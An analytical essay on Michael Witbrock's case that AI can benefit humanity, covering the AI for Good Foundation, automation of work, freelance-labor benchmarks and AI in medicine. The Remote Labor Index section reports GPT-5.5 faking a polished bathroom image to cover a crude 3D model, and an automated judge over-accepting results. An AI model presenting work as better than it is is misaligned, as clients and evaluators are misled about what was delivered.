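# Michael Witbrock's case that AI can benefit humanity

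## Witbrock's career and the founding of the AI for Good Foundation, 2015 to 2019

Michael Witbrock is a New Zealand computer scientist, a professor at the University of Auckland and the chairman of the AI for Good Foundation, a US charity he helped found. Since 2019 he has argued publicly that very capable artificial intelligence can benefit humanity broadly, provided that people build and steer it for that purpose. He has published one signed essay on the subject. The rest of his case appears in interviews, talks and institutional documents, often in other people's words.

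### From Cyc to Auckland

Witbrock comes from Christchurch and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In the AI Forum New Zealand podcast episode *The AI Opportunity for New Zealand with Professor Michael Witbrock*, he traced his career back to the age of 12, when he watched *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills all but one of the crew.

The job that bears most on Witbrock's later views was vice president of research at Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984, hoping to give a machine common sense. Staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a formal logical language, and a program called an inference engine would then derive conclusions from those entries that nobody had typed in. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million entries. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, called the project a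 "catastrophic failure", saying that it needed endless data and could not develop on its own.

At Cycorp, Witbrock led research on systems that reasoned through problems and explained their solutions in English, according to a June 2019 announcement by the University of Auckland. He also founded a company whose AI assistants talked with people and learned by asking them questions. In 2016 he moved to IBM, where he worked on combining machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, with explicit reasoning over stored knowledge.

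In *Learning to Reason*, a seminar he gave in November 2019, Witbrock granted that question-answering programs had made real progress, but pointed out that they typically worked by finding the stretch of text that contained the answer. The newer ones linked a few facts in a short chain. His criticism applies to the systems of 2019, not today's, but it explains what he went to Auckland to work on.

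The university announced that he had returned home to run a new Broad AI Lab under the Tertiary Education Commission's Entrepreneurial Universities scheme. Chris Hipkins, then education minister, put the government's investment at about NZ$4 million, but Computerworld New Zealand noted that he gave no full breakdown. Witbrock said he wanted the country to be at the forefront when AI came near its potential, but that nobody yet knew when that would be.

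### Broad AI and strong AI

In 2019 and 2020, Witbrock used "broad AI" to mean a system that applies knowledge and reasoning across many kinds of task. Most AI at the time was narrow. A program that played Go at championship level, for example, could not translate a sentence. IBM researchers also used the term. David Cox, who led a laboratory there, told the interview series Voices in AI that broad AI fell between narrow systems and the disputed idea of general intelligence. He meant systems that people can interpret and that draw on knowledge from several sources.

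According to a note under Witbrock's essay *Why it's ideal to delegate complex tasks to AI* (2019), the new laboratory aims to teach AI to transfer its skills to new and complex tasks, and to maximise the benefit to society. The Big Q advertised a 2020 public lecture by Witbrock on two paths to broad AI. One is learned skill, which has produced dramatic progress in recognising objects, translating and playing games. The other is the older tradition of knowledge and reasoning, to which Cyc belongs.

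Strong AI, a higher bar than broad AI, means AI whose general abilities match or exceed those of people. A broad system can attempt many kinds of task but could be mediocre at all of them. Witbrock later named his laboratory the Strong AI Lab. It works mainly on reasoning and natural language, and his University of Auckland staff profile, *Michael Witbrock*, describes an additional focus on "the best social and civilizational impacts". He also founded the NAOInstitute, a university institute for natural, artificial and organisational intelligence, according to the University of Auckland's *The architects of AI* (2024).

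The charity's early projects used narrow AI, but the hopes Witbrock voiced in 2019 concern strong AI, so success in those projects would be only weak evidence about what strong AI can do for humanity.

### How the AI for Good Foundation began

The AI for Good Foundation's *About us* page gives 2015 as the founding year. James Hodson, the chief executive, explained on Practical AI's *Making the world a better place at the AI for Good Foundation* (2019) that the idea came out of workshops at Stanford University in 2014, where AI researchers discussed which problems deserved their next 10 or 15 years. The legal organisation is slightly younger. According to the AI for Good Foundation's *Application for Recognition of Exemption*, its request to the US tax authorities for charitable status, the founders incorporated it on 8 February 2016. (A separate venture with almost the same name belongs to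 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which describes it in ITU's *About us*.)

The charity had four initial directors. Hodson had led AI research at Bloomberg, the financial information company, where Stefano Pacifico had been his colleague. Gary Marcus was a professor at New York University and ran a start-up called Geometric Intelligence. Witbrock was still head of research at Cycorp and at a second company, Lucid.ai. The application lists Hodson as working 40 hours a week for the charity and the others one hour each. Witbrock clearly supported the charity, since he approved its bylaws as a director. But Hodson signed the papers and has spoken for the charity most often since, so its statements may not all reflect Witbrock's opinions.

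The founders saw three obstacles to realising AI's benefits. First, researchers lacked a common vision, and their work was fragmented and hard to reproduce. Second, they had too few places to talk with practitioners, policymakers and the public. Third, research funding favoured military uses over projects of direct social benefit. Elsewhere in the application, the founders wrote that advertising, like the military, took far more than its share. Witbrock had first-hand experience of military work. In 2005 he had co-written papers on Cyc's terrorism knowledge base and on a Cyc network-security tool that a team at US Strategic Command tried out.

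Hodson was blunter about the commercial part of the complaint. In *James Hodson ’10 Promotes the Use of ‘AI for Good’*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, Miller (2017) reported his view that companies such as Google had kept the best data and the best people to themselves, and that much of the field was busy optimising advertisements. The foundation now asks on its website what would happen if people developed AI "to serve humanity rather than commerce".

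On Practical AI, Hodson made a more specific argument about careers. Junior academics need publications to get tenure, and it is easiest to publish where funding and data already exist. Problems such as hunger or dirty water tend to come with neither. When he asked researchers whether they wanted their work to do social good, they always answered "yes, but". If Hodson is right, the field has plenty of goodwill but lacks data, money and contacts.

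The founders had less patience with the worry that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In the application, they complained of "fear mongering" and of organisations "nominally devoted" to preventing the end of society. Hodson told Miller that general AI was too far off for such questions to be worth thinking about. He later softened his tone, saying he had the utmost respect for Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, but he still thought it was a mistake to believe in an existential threat in the foreseeable future. Witbrock's research suggests a different view, since a laboratory for broad AI, and later for strong AI, makes sense only to someone who considers general machine intelligence a serious prospect.

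### The remedy and the money

The founders proposed to remedy this with workshops and conferences, public education, guidelines on ethics and reproducible research, free shared tools, and a set of prestigious research awards. The organisation would devote 30% of its time to tools, 25% to education, and 15% each to workshops and awards. In a worked example, a committee has $100,000 to spend in one year on AI for monitoring and controlling environments and splits it into grants of $5,000 to $25,000.

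The AI for Good Foundation forecast revenue of about $1.7 million for 2016 and $3.3 million over three years, and planned to spend $350,000 in the first year on grants and other programmes. But according to its profile on InfluenceWatch, a site that tracks US nonprofits, before 2021 the foundation filed the short electronic notice meant for organisations with revenue of $50,000 or less. On that income it cannot have funded grants at anything like the planned scale. Its revenue reached $126,402 in 2021 and about $1.1 million in 2022.

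The Sustainable Development Goals now define the charity's mission, but they do not appear in the 2016 application. United Nations members adopted the 17 goals in 2015, covering areas including poverty, hunger, health, education, gender equality, clean water and climate. Hodson told Practical AI that the founders had been wondering which social problems to attack first, and found that the UN "had already done this work for us". By August 2017, when Miller wrote, the charity was using the goals as its guide. This was probably wise, because it spared a handful of AI researchers from ranking the world's problems themselves. But it can't have narrowed their options very much, since the goals cover most of what governments do.

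### Two projects and their results

The best-documented early project is a soybean-breeding competition that Syngenta, a large agricultural company, launched with the foundation in early 2017. Entrants received data on seed genetics, soil, weather and climate, and had to build a model to pick out the varieties worth planting. Tzvi Aviv and Vanessa Lundsgaard-Nielsen won. The advertised first prize was $7,500, but Syngenta's later announcement put their prize at $5,000. *Ensemble of Cubist models for soy yield prediction* (2017), their entry, combined forecasts from several Cubist models, which are sets of if-then rules, each with a simple formula. Syngenta praised the entry as an aid to breeders choosing soybean lines for commercial production, but did not report any yield gains in the field.

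In 2019 Hodson made a much larger claim about what he called the Food Security AI Challenge, which appears to be the same programme or a wider one that included it. He told Practical AI that seed companies improve yields by roughly 1% a year and that the challenge's models had raised this to 1.5%, which he called a 50% improvement. That is correct for the growth rate, but a listener could easily think he meant a 50% larger harvest. Compounded from 2019 to 2050, growth of 1% a year would leave yields 36% higher, and growth of 1.5% would leave them 59% higher. Hodson thought food production needed to double by 2050, and doubling yields in that time would take growth of nearly 2.3% a year.

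An extra half a point across the American Midwest would still be worth having. But the only account of this gain comes from the foundation itself, and Hodson spoke of the effect it could have "if implemented across the board". The figure seems to be a model's estimate that has not yet been tried on farms.

Outside sources better document the foundation's other lasting project, the Fragile Earth workshop, though its result is more modest. According to AI for Good Foundation's *Fragile Earth*, the foundation has organised this annual workshop on data science for climate and the environment since 2016, with partners including IBM Research, the World Resources Institute and the food company Cargill. A US Department of Energy database lists the 2023 *Fragile Earth* meeting. Eftelioglu, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile Earth*, describe the workshop as a recurring event at KDD, a major data-mining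 conference, and Cambridge University Press invites its contributors to submit their papers to a peer-reviewed special collection. The founders therefore did create one of the forums they had said the field lacked. These records don't show whether any of the papers has changed how anyone manages land or energy.

Hodson acknowledged that in some early projects volunteers joined the first call, and perhaps the first site visit, but then turned to other priorities, disappointing nonprofits and government agencies. The foundation began asking volunteers how many hours they would give and assigned each team an academic mentor. Even with a working model, he said, the hardest part was getting people to change the way they did things. More capable AI does not remove that difficulty, and anyone arguing for AI's benefits has to address it.

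### "Must" and "will"

When Witbrock returned to New Zealand, the University of Auckland's press writer cited the foundation in an announcement as proof of his outlook. The writer said that many people, including scientists, fear the power of AI, especially its use in weapons, but that Witbrock felt strongly that AI "must and will be a force for good". Witbrock was more careful in the quotation that follows, saying that if machines do become as smart as people, or smarter, they "must be for the good of humankind".

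The press writer has confused a demand ("must") with a forecast ("will"). A forecast needs evidence about who will own the machines, what the owners will use them for and whether anyone can control them. Witbrock makes no forecast about benefit in the quoted sentence, and he leaves open whether such machines will arrive at all.

Witbrock probably used "must" to state a requirement rather than a prediction, though the word can also express confidence, as in "they must be home by now". He called the belief one of his motives for taking the Auckland job, and people seldom move countries to bring about something that will happen anyway. In the charity's founding case, its directors also argued that research money and academic careers pull AI away from social benefit, which is a reason to doubt that AI will be a force for good if everyone leaves it alone.

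Witbrock may also have said "will" in a part of the conversation that the university did not quote. He had the chance to make the case in his own words in the essay he signed two months later, in August.

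## Why he thinks AI can do what people cannot, and what happens to work, 2019 to 2020

### The argument from complexity

Witbrock opened the August 2019 essay with a letter that Samuel Butler, later a famous novelist, sent to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Butler thought machines were evolving towards and beyond human ability, and that people might already have lost any war against them. Witbrock took up the idea that machines evolve, but not the idea of a war. Machines took over much of the world's physical work long ago, he wrote, and AI is the idea that they can take over mental work too.

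His reason for welcoming this begins with the limits of the human mind. People can attend to little at once, can consider only a few concepts together, and are slow to explain them to one another. These limits do little harm in everyday life. But biology, economies, large software systems and social networks are so complex that people have to oversimplify them, and Witbrock thought this made mistakes almost certain. A machine that could track many more causes and effects at once would not have to simplify so much. For example, if a patient takes ten drugs, they can interact in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and no doctor thinks through them all before writing a prescription.

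Medical research has the same trouble on a larger scale. *AI for everyone and the end of work as we know it*, a University of Auckland profile by Gilbert Wong from April 2020, cites a publishers' association's figure of about 3 million research articles a year across all fields. Witbrock told Wong that a new paper in molecular biology came out every few seconds, and that medicine was missing advances "because we can't read our own literature". He must have been exaggerating, since 3 million a year is about one paper every ten seconds for all fields combined. But the problem is real, because a field with just 1% of the total would still produce 30,000 papers a year, and a researcher who read eight every working day would get through only about 2,000.

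Witbrock argued that even thousands of researchers still have "a bandwidth problem", so dividing the reading among specialists is not enough. An expert on one protein has to find out that a stranger's result is relevant to it, and slow communication is one of the limits Witbrock started from.

In the essay he imagined doctors and AI designing a treatment together. The AI would draw on the whole medical literature, the records of comparable patients, and the genomes of the patient and the pathogen. The human team would contribute specialist and local knowledge, empathy and care. Between them they would understand the disease as it occurred in that patient and find a treatment to reverse it with as little harm as possible.

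This argument is most convincing where the knowledge exists but is scattered. Reading helps less with forecasting an economy, because nobody has recorded much of what a forecaster would need to know, and people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. Witbrock's hope that AI could let people "fully understand" the causes in biology is probably also too high, since AI cannot read the results of experiments that nobody has run. AI would still be useful if it simplified less badly than people do.

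If a case is too complex for the doctors to understand, they can't check the AI's reasoning step by step, so it is harder to see how they would catch its mistakes. Doctors often use treatments without understanding how they work. They could prescribe aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts because they had seen it work in a great many patients. A treatment designed for one person has no such record, so the more closely AI fits a treatment to the patient, the more the doctors have to take on trust.

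### No ceiling at the human level

The essay's argument depends on machines that can reason broadly, which some people doubt anyone can build. In 2020 Witbrock gave Wong a reason to expect machines much more intelligent than people. He said that humans are the smartest animals on earth, but that they became smarter than rather similar animals only recently, and that the gap between a person and an octopus, a dolphin or a kea "is not that great". In Wong's paraphrase, people have seen so few examples of intelligence that human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible.

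It is a good argument, and one can add to it. The first species clever enough to build a civilisation would be the cleverest it knew of, even if much greater intelligence were possible. Brains also have limits that computers don't. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody can enlarge or copy it. Witbrock himself mentioned unreliable memory and the single "thread of attention" that stops people from doing several things at once.

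But all this shows only that nothing special happens at the human level, not when AI might pass it. Witbrock told Wong there was already enough evidence that AI would be smarter than humans, but comparing people with dolphins is no evidence of what engineers can build, or how soon. He had been more careful in the essay, where he admitted that nobody knows how difficult broad reasoning is, because humans are the only example. He was nearly certain only that general AI would arrive within another 156 years, the time that had passed since Butler's letter, though he thought it would probably come much sooner.

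The argument also doesn't establish whose goals the machines will serve. A system could be better than any person at finding ways to reach a goal and use that skill for whoever owns it. This is a larger gap in a case that AI can benefit humanity than the missing date.

Landgrebe and Smith reject even the modest conclusion. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that no model or algorithm can be complex enough to come close to human language and social skill. Much like Witbrock, they start with systems too complex for people to model, but they count the human mind among those systems and conclude that nobody can build its equal. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown this to be impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Engineers also do not need a model of the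 brain. They train language models on examples, and these models now handle language very well.

### Chess and a cure for cancer

In 2020, Wong illustrated how far AI still had to go by pointing out that no AI was both great at chess and able to find a cure for cancer. Witbrock wanted a single system that could search all of medical research, work out how to take carbon out of the air and beat anyone at chess.

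By late 2026, general models largely have this breadth. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes one general model that writes software for days at a time, analyses financial data, designs hardware and controls simulated robots. Games no longer need dedicated programs either. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best general models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy card game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level.

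The cancer half of the comparison holds up better. Mythos 5.2, a companion model to Fable 5.2, scored 85.1% on a 24-hour test of designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work this way, so designing binders is a useful early step, but a cure must still pass years of testing in patients. Anthropic also deliberately keeps some of the breadth from the public. It diverts many biology questions put to Fable 5.2 to less capable models because the same knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Researchers must apply for fuller access.

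In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the new model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Mollick thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. But it is far more capable than the question-answering programs Witbrock was criticising in 2019, which makes his views on work more pressing now than when he voiced them.

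### The end of useful work

Witbrock told Wong that the common reassurance about jobs, that new kinds of work will appear as they did after the Industrial Revolution, "fundamentally misunderstands the goal of AI". He said AI researchers want to automate all the mental work that people do, including that of professors and reporters. Earlier machines did particular tasks, and the people they displaced could learn others. If the researchers succeed, a machine can learn the new job as easily as the old one, so changing jobs won't protect people.

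Witbrock concluded that if "everything we are useful for and necessary for will go away", societies can no longer value people for their usefulness and must value them "because of their inherent value as human beings". He believed this would be a return to an older attitude, because judging people by their utility was relatively recent. This history is doubtful, because the New Testament already has a rule that anyone unwilling to work should not eat, but his moral point doesn't depend on it.

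The forecast is less well supported. Witbrock called the change "inevitable", but his evidence was what AI researchers are trying to do, and they may fail. Even if a machine could do a job, it might cost too much, the law might reserve the job for a person, or customers might refuse the machine.

It is also unclear how the forecast fits with the essay he had signed eight months earlier. In it he wrote that AI must not threaten the material, social and psychological benefits that people now get from their roles. Read strictly, this rules out the future he described to Wong, in which the roles disappear. The two are compatible only if people can get the same benefits from something else. Other income can replace a wage, and people can find company outside work, but the feeling of being needed is harder to replace if, as Witbrock forecasts, nobody is needed.

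In the essay he suggested that societies reward people for their dealings with one another, their contributions to social and cultural life, their appreciation of art and nature, and their care for the earth. He hoped New Zealand would try this early. But caring for the earth and contributing to cultural life are useful, so at least part of his proposal looks more like a change in which useful things people are paid for than an end to usefulness.

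### Comparative advantage and the human touch

Many economists would say that Witbrock has overlooked comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by dividing work between them even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 60 letters, while a clerk can draft one contract or answer six letters. If the clerk spends the hour answering six letters, the system saves six minutes, in which it can draft two contracts, while the clerk could have drafted only one. So the office gets more done by leaving some letters to the clerk, even though the system answers them ten times as fast.

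But no employer will pay the clerk more for those six letters than six minutes of computing would cost. The clerk can earn up to $30 an hour if computing costs $300 an hour, but only $3 if it costs $30. Comparative advantage ensures that people can still do something worthwhile, but not that they can live on what it pays, and it protects them less as computing gets cheaper.

Economists also point to services that customers want from a person. Machines have outplayed every chess champion for years, but professional players still make a living because spectators want to watch people. Two articles from the months around Witbrock's interview make a more general argument. TechCentral's *Work is part of being human* (2019) concludes that robots will not stop people from working. In the University of Auckland's *The human advantage in the age of machines* (2020), Darl Kolb, a professor there, recommended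 responding to AI by honouring what is human.

This shows that Witbrock's "everything" is too strong. When a customer is paying for a person's company or attention, a machine by definition cannot supply it. It is less clear that such work could employ most people. Very few chess players earn a living from the game, and the customers for human service need incomes of their own.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts in *Import AI 464* (2026) that people will invent new tasks and use AI to make themselves more productive. But AI systems are also improving and learning to use the same software as their human competitors. Clark is betting that AI's economically useful abilities will grow faster than people can find new advantages over it. This is a better argument than Witbrock's because it relies on rates that researchers can measure rather than on what AI's developers intend.

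### The Remote Labor Index

The most direct measurement is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether AI agents could complete real freelance projects. The researchers collected 240 projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, audio editing, product design and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

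An agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it succeeded on were mostly cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Agents often handed in incomplete or corrupted files, and sometimes delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes.

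Progress since then has been very fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise up to July came from better test conditions as well as better models. Each agent got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

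Cost also matters because of what comparative advantage implies about wages. The July testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, including failed attempts, compared with an average human price of $633. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $360. These figures are rough upper limits and exclude the time a client spends checking which results are acceptable.

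That checking can be hard. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. On one architectural job, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a handsome picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice the mismatch. Witbrock's doctors would face the same difficulty in checking a treatment they could not fully follow.

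Mazeika and colleagues agree with Witbrock about new jobs. They write that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. But an AI that could do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they appeared.

Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do everyone's job. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance projects because they are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price. Most employees have to work out what needs doing, ask colleagues, deal with clients and answer for the result months later. The index leaves out physical work and any work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team.

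Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on work closer to an ordinary job, using tasks from its own office such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November and found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An assistant that gets two-thirds of a task right can save a colleague time, but the colleague still has to do the rest.

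### What has happened to freelancers

Freelancers should feel the effects of AI early, because a client who no longer needs them stops posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models.

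Siddiq and Zhang also examined how well a freelancer's education, job history, profile and client ratings predicted who got hired. In the exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these factors dropped by about 7.8% after ChatGPT appeared, while the posted hourly rate became a better predictor. Witbrock had expected people to stop being useful, but clients in this market have so far kept hiring them, though they care somewhat less about expertise and more about price.

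New work has also appeared, as the economists would expect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets than others. But MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that while fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher, posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts also involved about 41% more hours. The new projects therefore seem to be bigger jobs at about the same rate of pay.

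A 7% fall in demand is far from the end of work. But Siddiq and Zhang's data stop in March 2026, and no agent had a published score above 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index until that July. Their result comes from a period when AI could finish almost none of freelancers' projects alone, so it is a poor guide to a market in which AI can finish two in five.

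## Medicine, safety and sharing the gains, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public became interested in things Witbrock had been saying for years. In February 2023 he told radio listeners to expect far more disruption than social media had caused in its early years, according to RNZ's *AI gathers pace* (2023). That May he spoke in Warkworth, a town north of Auckland, to the University of the Third Age, which runs talks for retired people. According to *Systems are doing it for themselves*, a local news report on the talk, he compared AI with the invention of writing and the printing press. He said people's lives with AI could be "the best they've ever been", but only if people faced what was coming and pushed it in that direction. This is clearer than the "must" of 2019 because it makes the benefit depend on what people do.

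### Talking at the speed of a modem

Witbrock told the Warkworth audience that human brains can't network fast enough to understand something as complicated as molecular biology. He had made the same argument in his 2019 essay, and now added numbers. He said he was talking at about 100 bits a second (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), the speed of a 1978 modem, which sent data down a telephone line. By 1986 modems could manage 4,800 bits a second, as much as 48 people talking at once.

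Published measurements of speech are lower. In the study behind CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, counting a syllable as less informative if the one before made it easy to guess. Every language conveyed roughly 39 bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate only 13 for English narration, because they assume that context makes most letters predictable and each adds about one bit. The 1986 modem therefore matches about 120 speakers at 39 bits a second, or about 370 at 13.

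Even so, 100 bits a second is a reasonable number to compare with a modem. A simple modem sends about eight bits for every letter, however predictable the letter is. At 160 words a minute and five letters a word, that comes to 107 bits a second. If the lower figures are right, people are even slower than Witbrock said.

Zheng and Meister also found that people take in information about as slowly as they put it out. Typists, card memorisers and people solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded all work at about 10 bits a second, though the senses gather about a billion. A faster connection between two biologists would therefore help them very little, which supports Witbrock's view that they need a different kind of help. Hospitals, for example, have had fast networks for decades, but moving a scan quickly between buildings doesn't diagnose the patient. The finding doesn't show that AI can provide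 the help biologists need.

### A computer to match every brain

Witbrock also estimated that "at the current rate of progress" the fastest single computer would have more capacity than all human brains combined by around 2050. According to a 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to do what a brain does. Eight billion brains would then equal 8 × 10^24 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2023 managed about 10^18. For Witbrock's estimate to hold, the fastest computer would have to become 8 million times faster by 2050, which is about 23 doublings in 27 years, or one every 14 months.

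This was a fair reading of the record. The fastest machine on the first TOP500 list of supercomputers, in June 1993, did about 60 billion operations a second. Reaching 10^18 a second took 24 doublings in 30 years, or one every 15 months.

Since then the pace has dropped. TOP500 (2026) ranked LineShine, a Chinese machine, first in June with 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second. It was still first in November, on a list with only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record was 1.194 × 10^18 in mid-2023, so it has less than doubled in three and a half years, whereas Witbrock's date required three doublings.

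The new hardware has gone to AI data centres instead, as Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI machines doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching the equivalent of 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2026.

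| Which machine | Time to double | When it would match 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest on the TOP500 list, 1993 to 2023 | 15 months | about 2052 |
| Fastest on the TOP500 list since 2023 | about 4 years | 2110s |
| Largest AI data centre since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 7 months | about 2034 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. TOP500 measures high-precision arithmetic on a real calculation, while the data-centre figure adds up the chips' theoretical performance at the lower precision that AI uses. The 2034 date also looks unlikely, because chips would first have to become much more efficient. An H100 does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so Witbrock's machine would need one for every person alive. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, these chips would use more than twice the electricity the world now generates.

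Little in his case depends on the date. If people communicate as slowly as a 1978 modem, eight billion brains never work as one mind, and a computer with far less capacity than all those brains combined could outdo any team people can assemble. A machine with enough capacity would still need good software to be useful.

### Will any disease still threaten people in 2053?

Witbrock said that evening that biology had reached the point with AI that electronics had reached in 1984, and that he "would be surprised" if any disease still threatened humans in 30 years. A year later, *AI expert says human displacement likely in 10 years* (Watson, 2024) quoted him as seeing "a very good possibility" that within his lifetime people would no longer get diseases at all. He wanted biomedicine to come before every other use of AI.

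He proposed to Watson that cancer could be cured by reading the DNA of many of a patient's cells, working out the original version they have in common, and rewriting every cell to match. Reading the DNA is feasible now, but rewriting it is hard because a body has some 30 trillion cells and a few missed cancer cells can grow back. He mentioned sickle cell anaemia as a disease that gene editing already cures, but in that treatment doctors take blood-forming cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back, which nobody can do with a whole body. The cells also should not all match, because immune cells rearrange some of their DNA to recognise different infections and a uniform rewrite would undo that.

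The comparison with electronics has a similar weakness. Engineers can test a chip the same day they design it, but nobody designed the lung, and researchers have to test a lung drug in patients for months or years.

Rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine found with AI, gives an idea of how long this takes. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company has said it needed only about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it had by early 2021. In September 2026 it announced, in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, that a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval, had treated its first patient. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to the same announcement, the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if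 things go well. That would be 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after the company had its candidate drug.

Faster reasoning can't shorten most of that time by much. Doctors have to find enough willing patients with an uncommon disease. They then have to wait, because lungs scar slowly and a drug that slows the scarring looks like a placebo at first. Finding rare side effects also takes many patients. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

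AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients. If better predictions raised that to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments, even if each trial took just as long. This is probably the best argument for Witbrock's optimism. A Phase 3 success for rentosertib would be some evidence for it, though only from one drug.

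Even then, "any" is a very strong word. There is time for only about three rounds of development as long as rentosertib's between 2023 and 2053, so researchers could not fail often with the hardest diseases. Bacteria and viruses also evolve to escape treatments. And a cure must reach the sick to end a disease. Tuberculosis has been curable since the middle of the last century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year.

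In an interview with the journalist Owen Poland (2024), Witbrock addressed this problem in another field, suggesting using robots on a large scale to carry surplus food to people in need. His forecast for medicine also needs a similar way to distribute the benefits.

### Safer than what?

Medicine also provides the best test of an argument Witbrock made about safety in 2024. He told the University of Auckland that there were valid reasons for concern, but he rejected the demand that every application of AI be 100% safe before use. People run most present systems, and those systems often cause unintended harm, especially to minorities they were not designed for. AI tends to make things up, but he said with a laugh that this is also "something humans do all the time". On this view, AI should be held to the human baseline, meaning the performance of the people or human-run system it would assist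 or replace.

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Gommers and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to radiologists working with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Among 1,000 women with cancer, screening would miss 195 cases with AI and 262 without it. A regulator who required perfection would reject the AI for missing 195 cancers, even though the usual reading misses more.

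The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit, because screening can pick up slow tumours that would never have hurt anyone. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure, because they include fast-growing ones that screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Radiologists also stayed involved throughout, so the trial didn't test how the AI would do alone. But interim results had already shown a 44% cut in their reading workload, which would be reason enough to use the AI if screening remained equally safe.

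Few uses of AI get a trial of this size. Tarre (2026), in *Doctor unveils AI governance test for human parity*, describes a cheaper method from Andrew Rochford, an Australian doctor. An organisation takes a sample of its AI's decisions, such as those on loans or insurance claims, and has qualified experts judge the same cases independently. This would turn Witbrock's comparison into a routine check. It would not catch a bias found in both the experts' judgments and the AI's decisions, and Witbrock's point about minorities suggests that there will be such biases.

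### What an average leaves out

Two systems can have the same average error rate even though one is much more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If their failures are independent, about ten clinics will fail, and almost certainly no more than 25. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same program, and there is a 1% chance that an update breaks it. The average is still ten, but if the update breaks the program, every clinic fails at once and patients can't go to another one instead. Human mistakes can be correlated too, as when a whole profession learns the same wrong treatment, but software makes this much easier.

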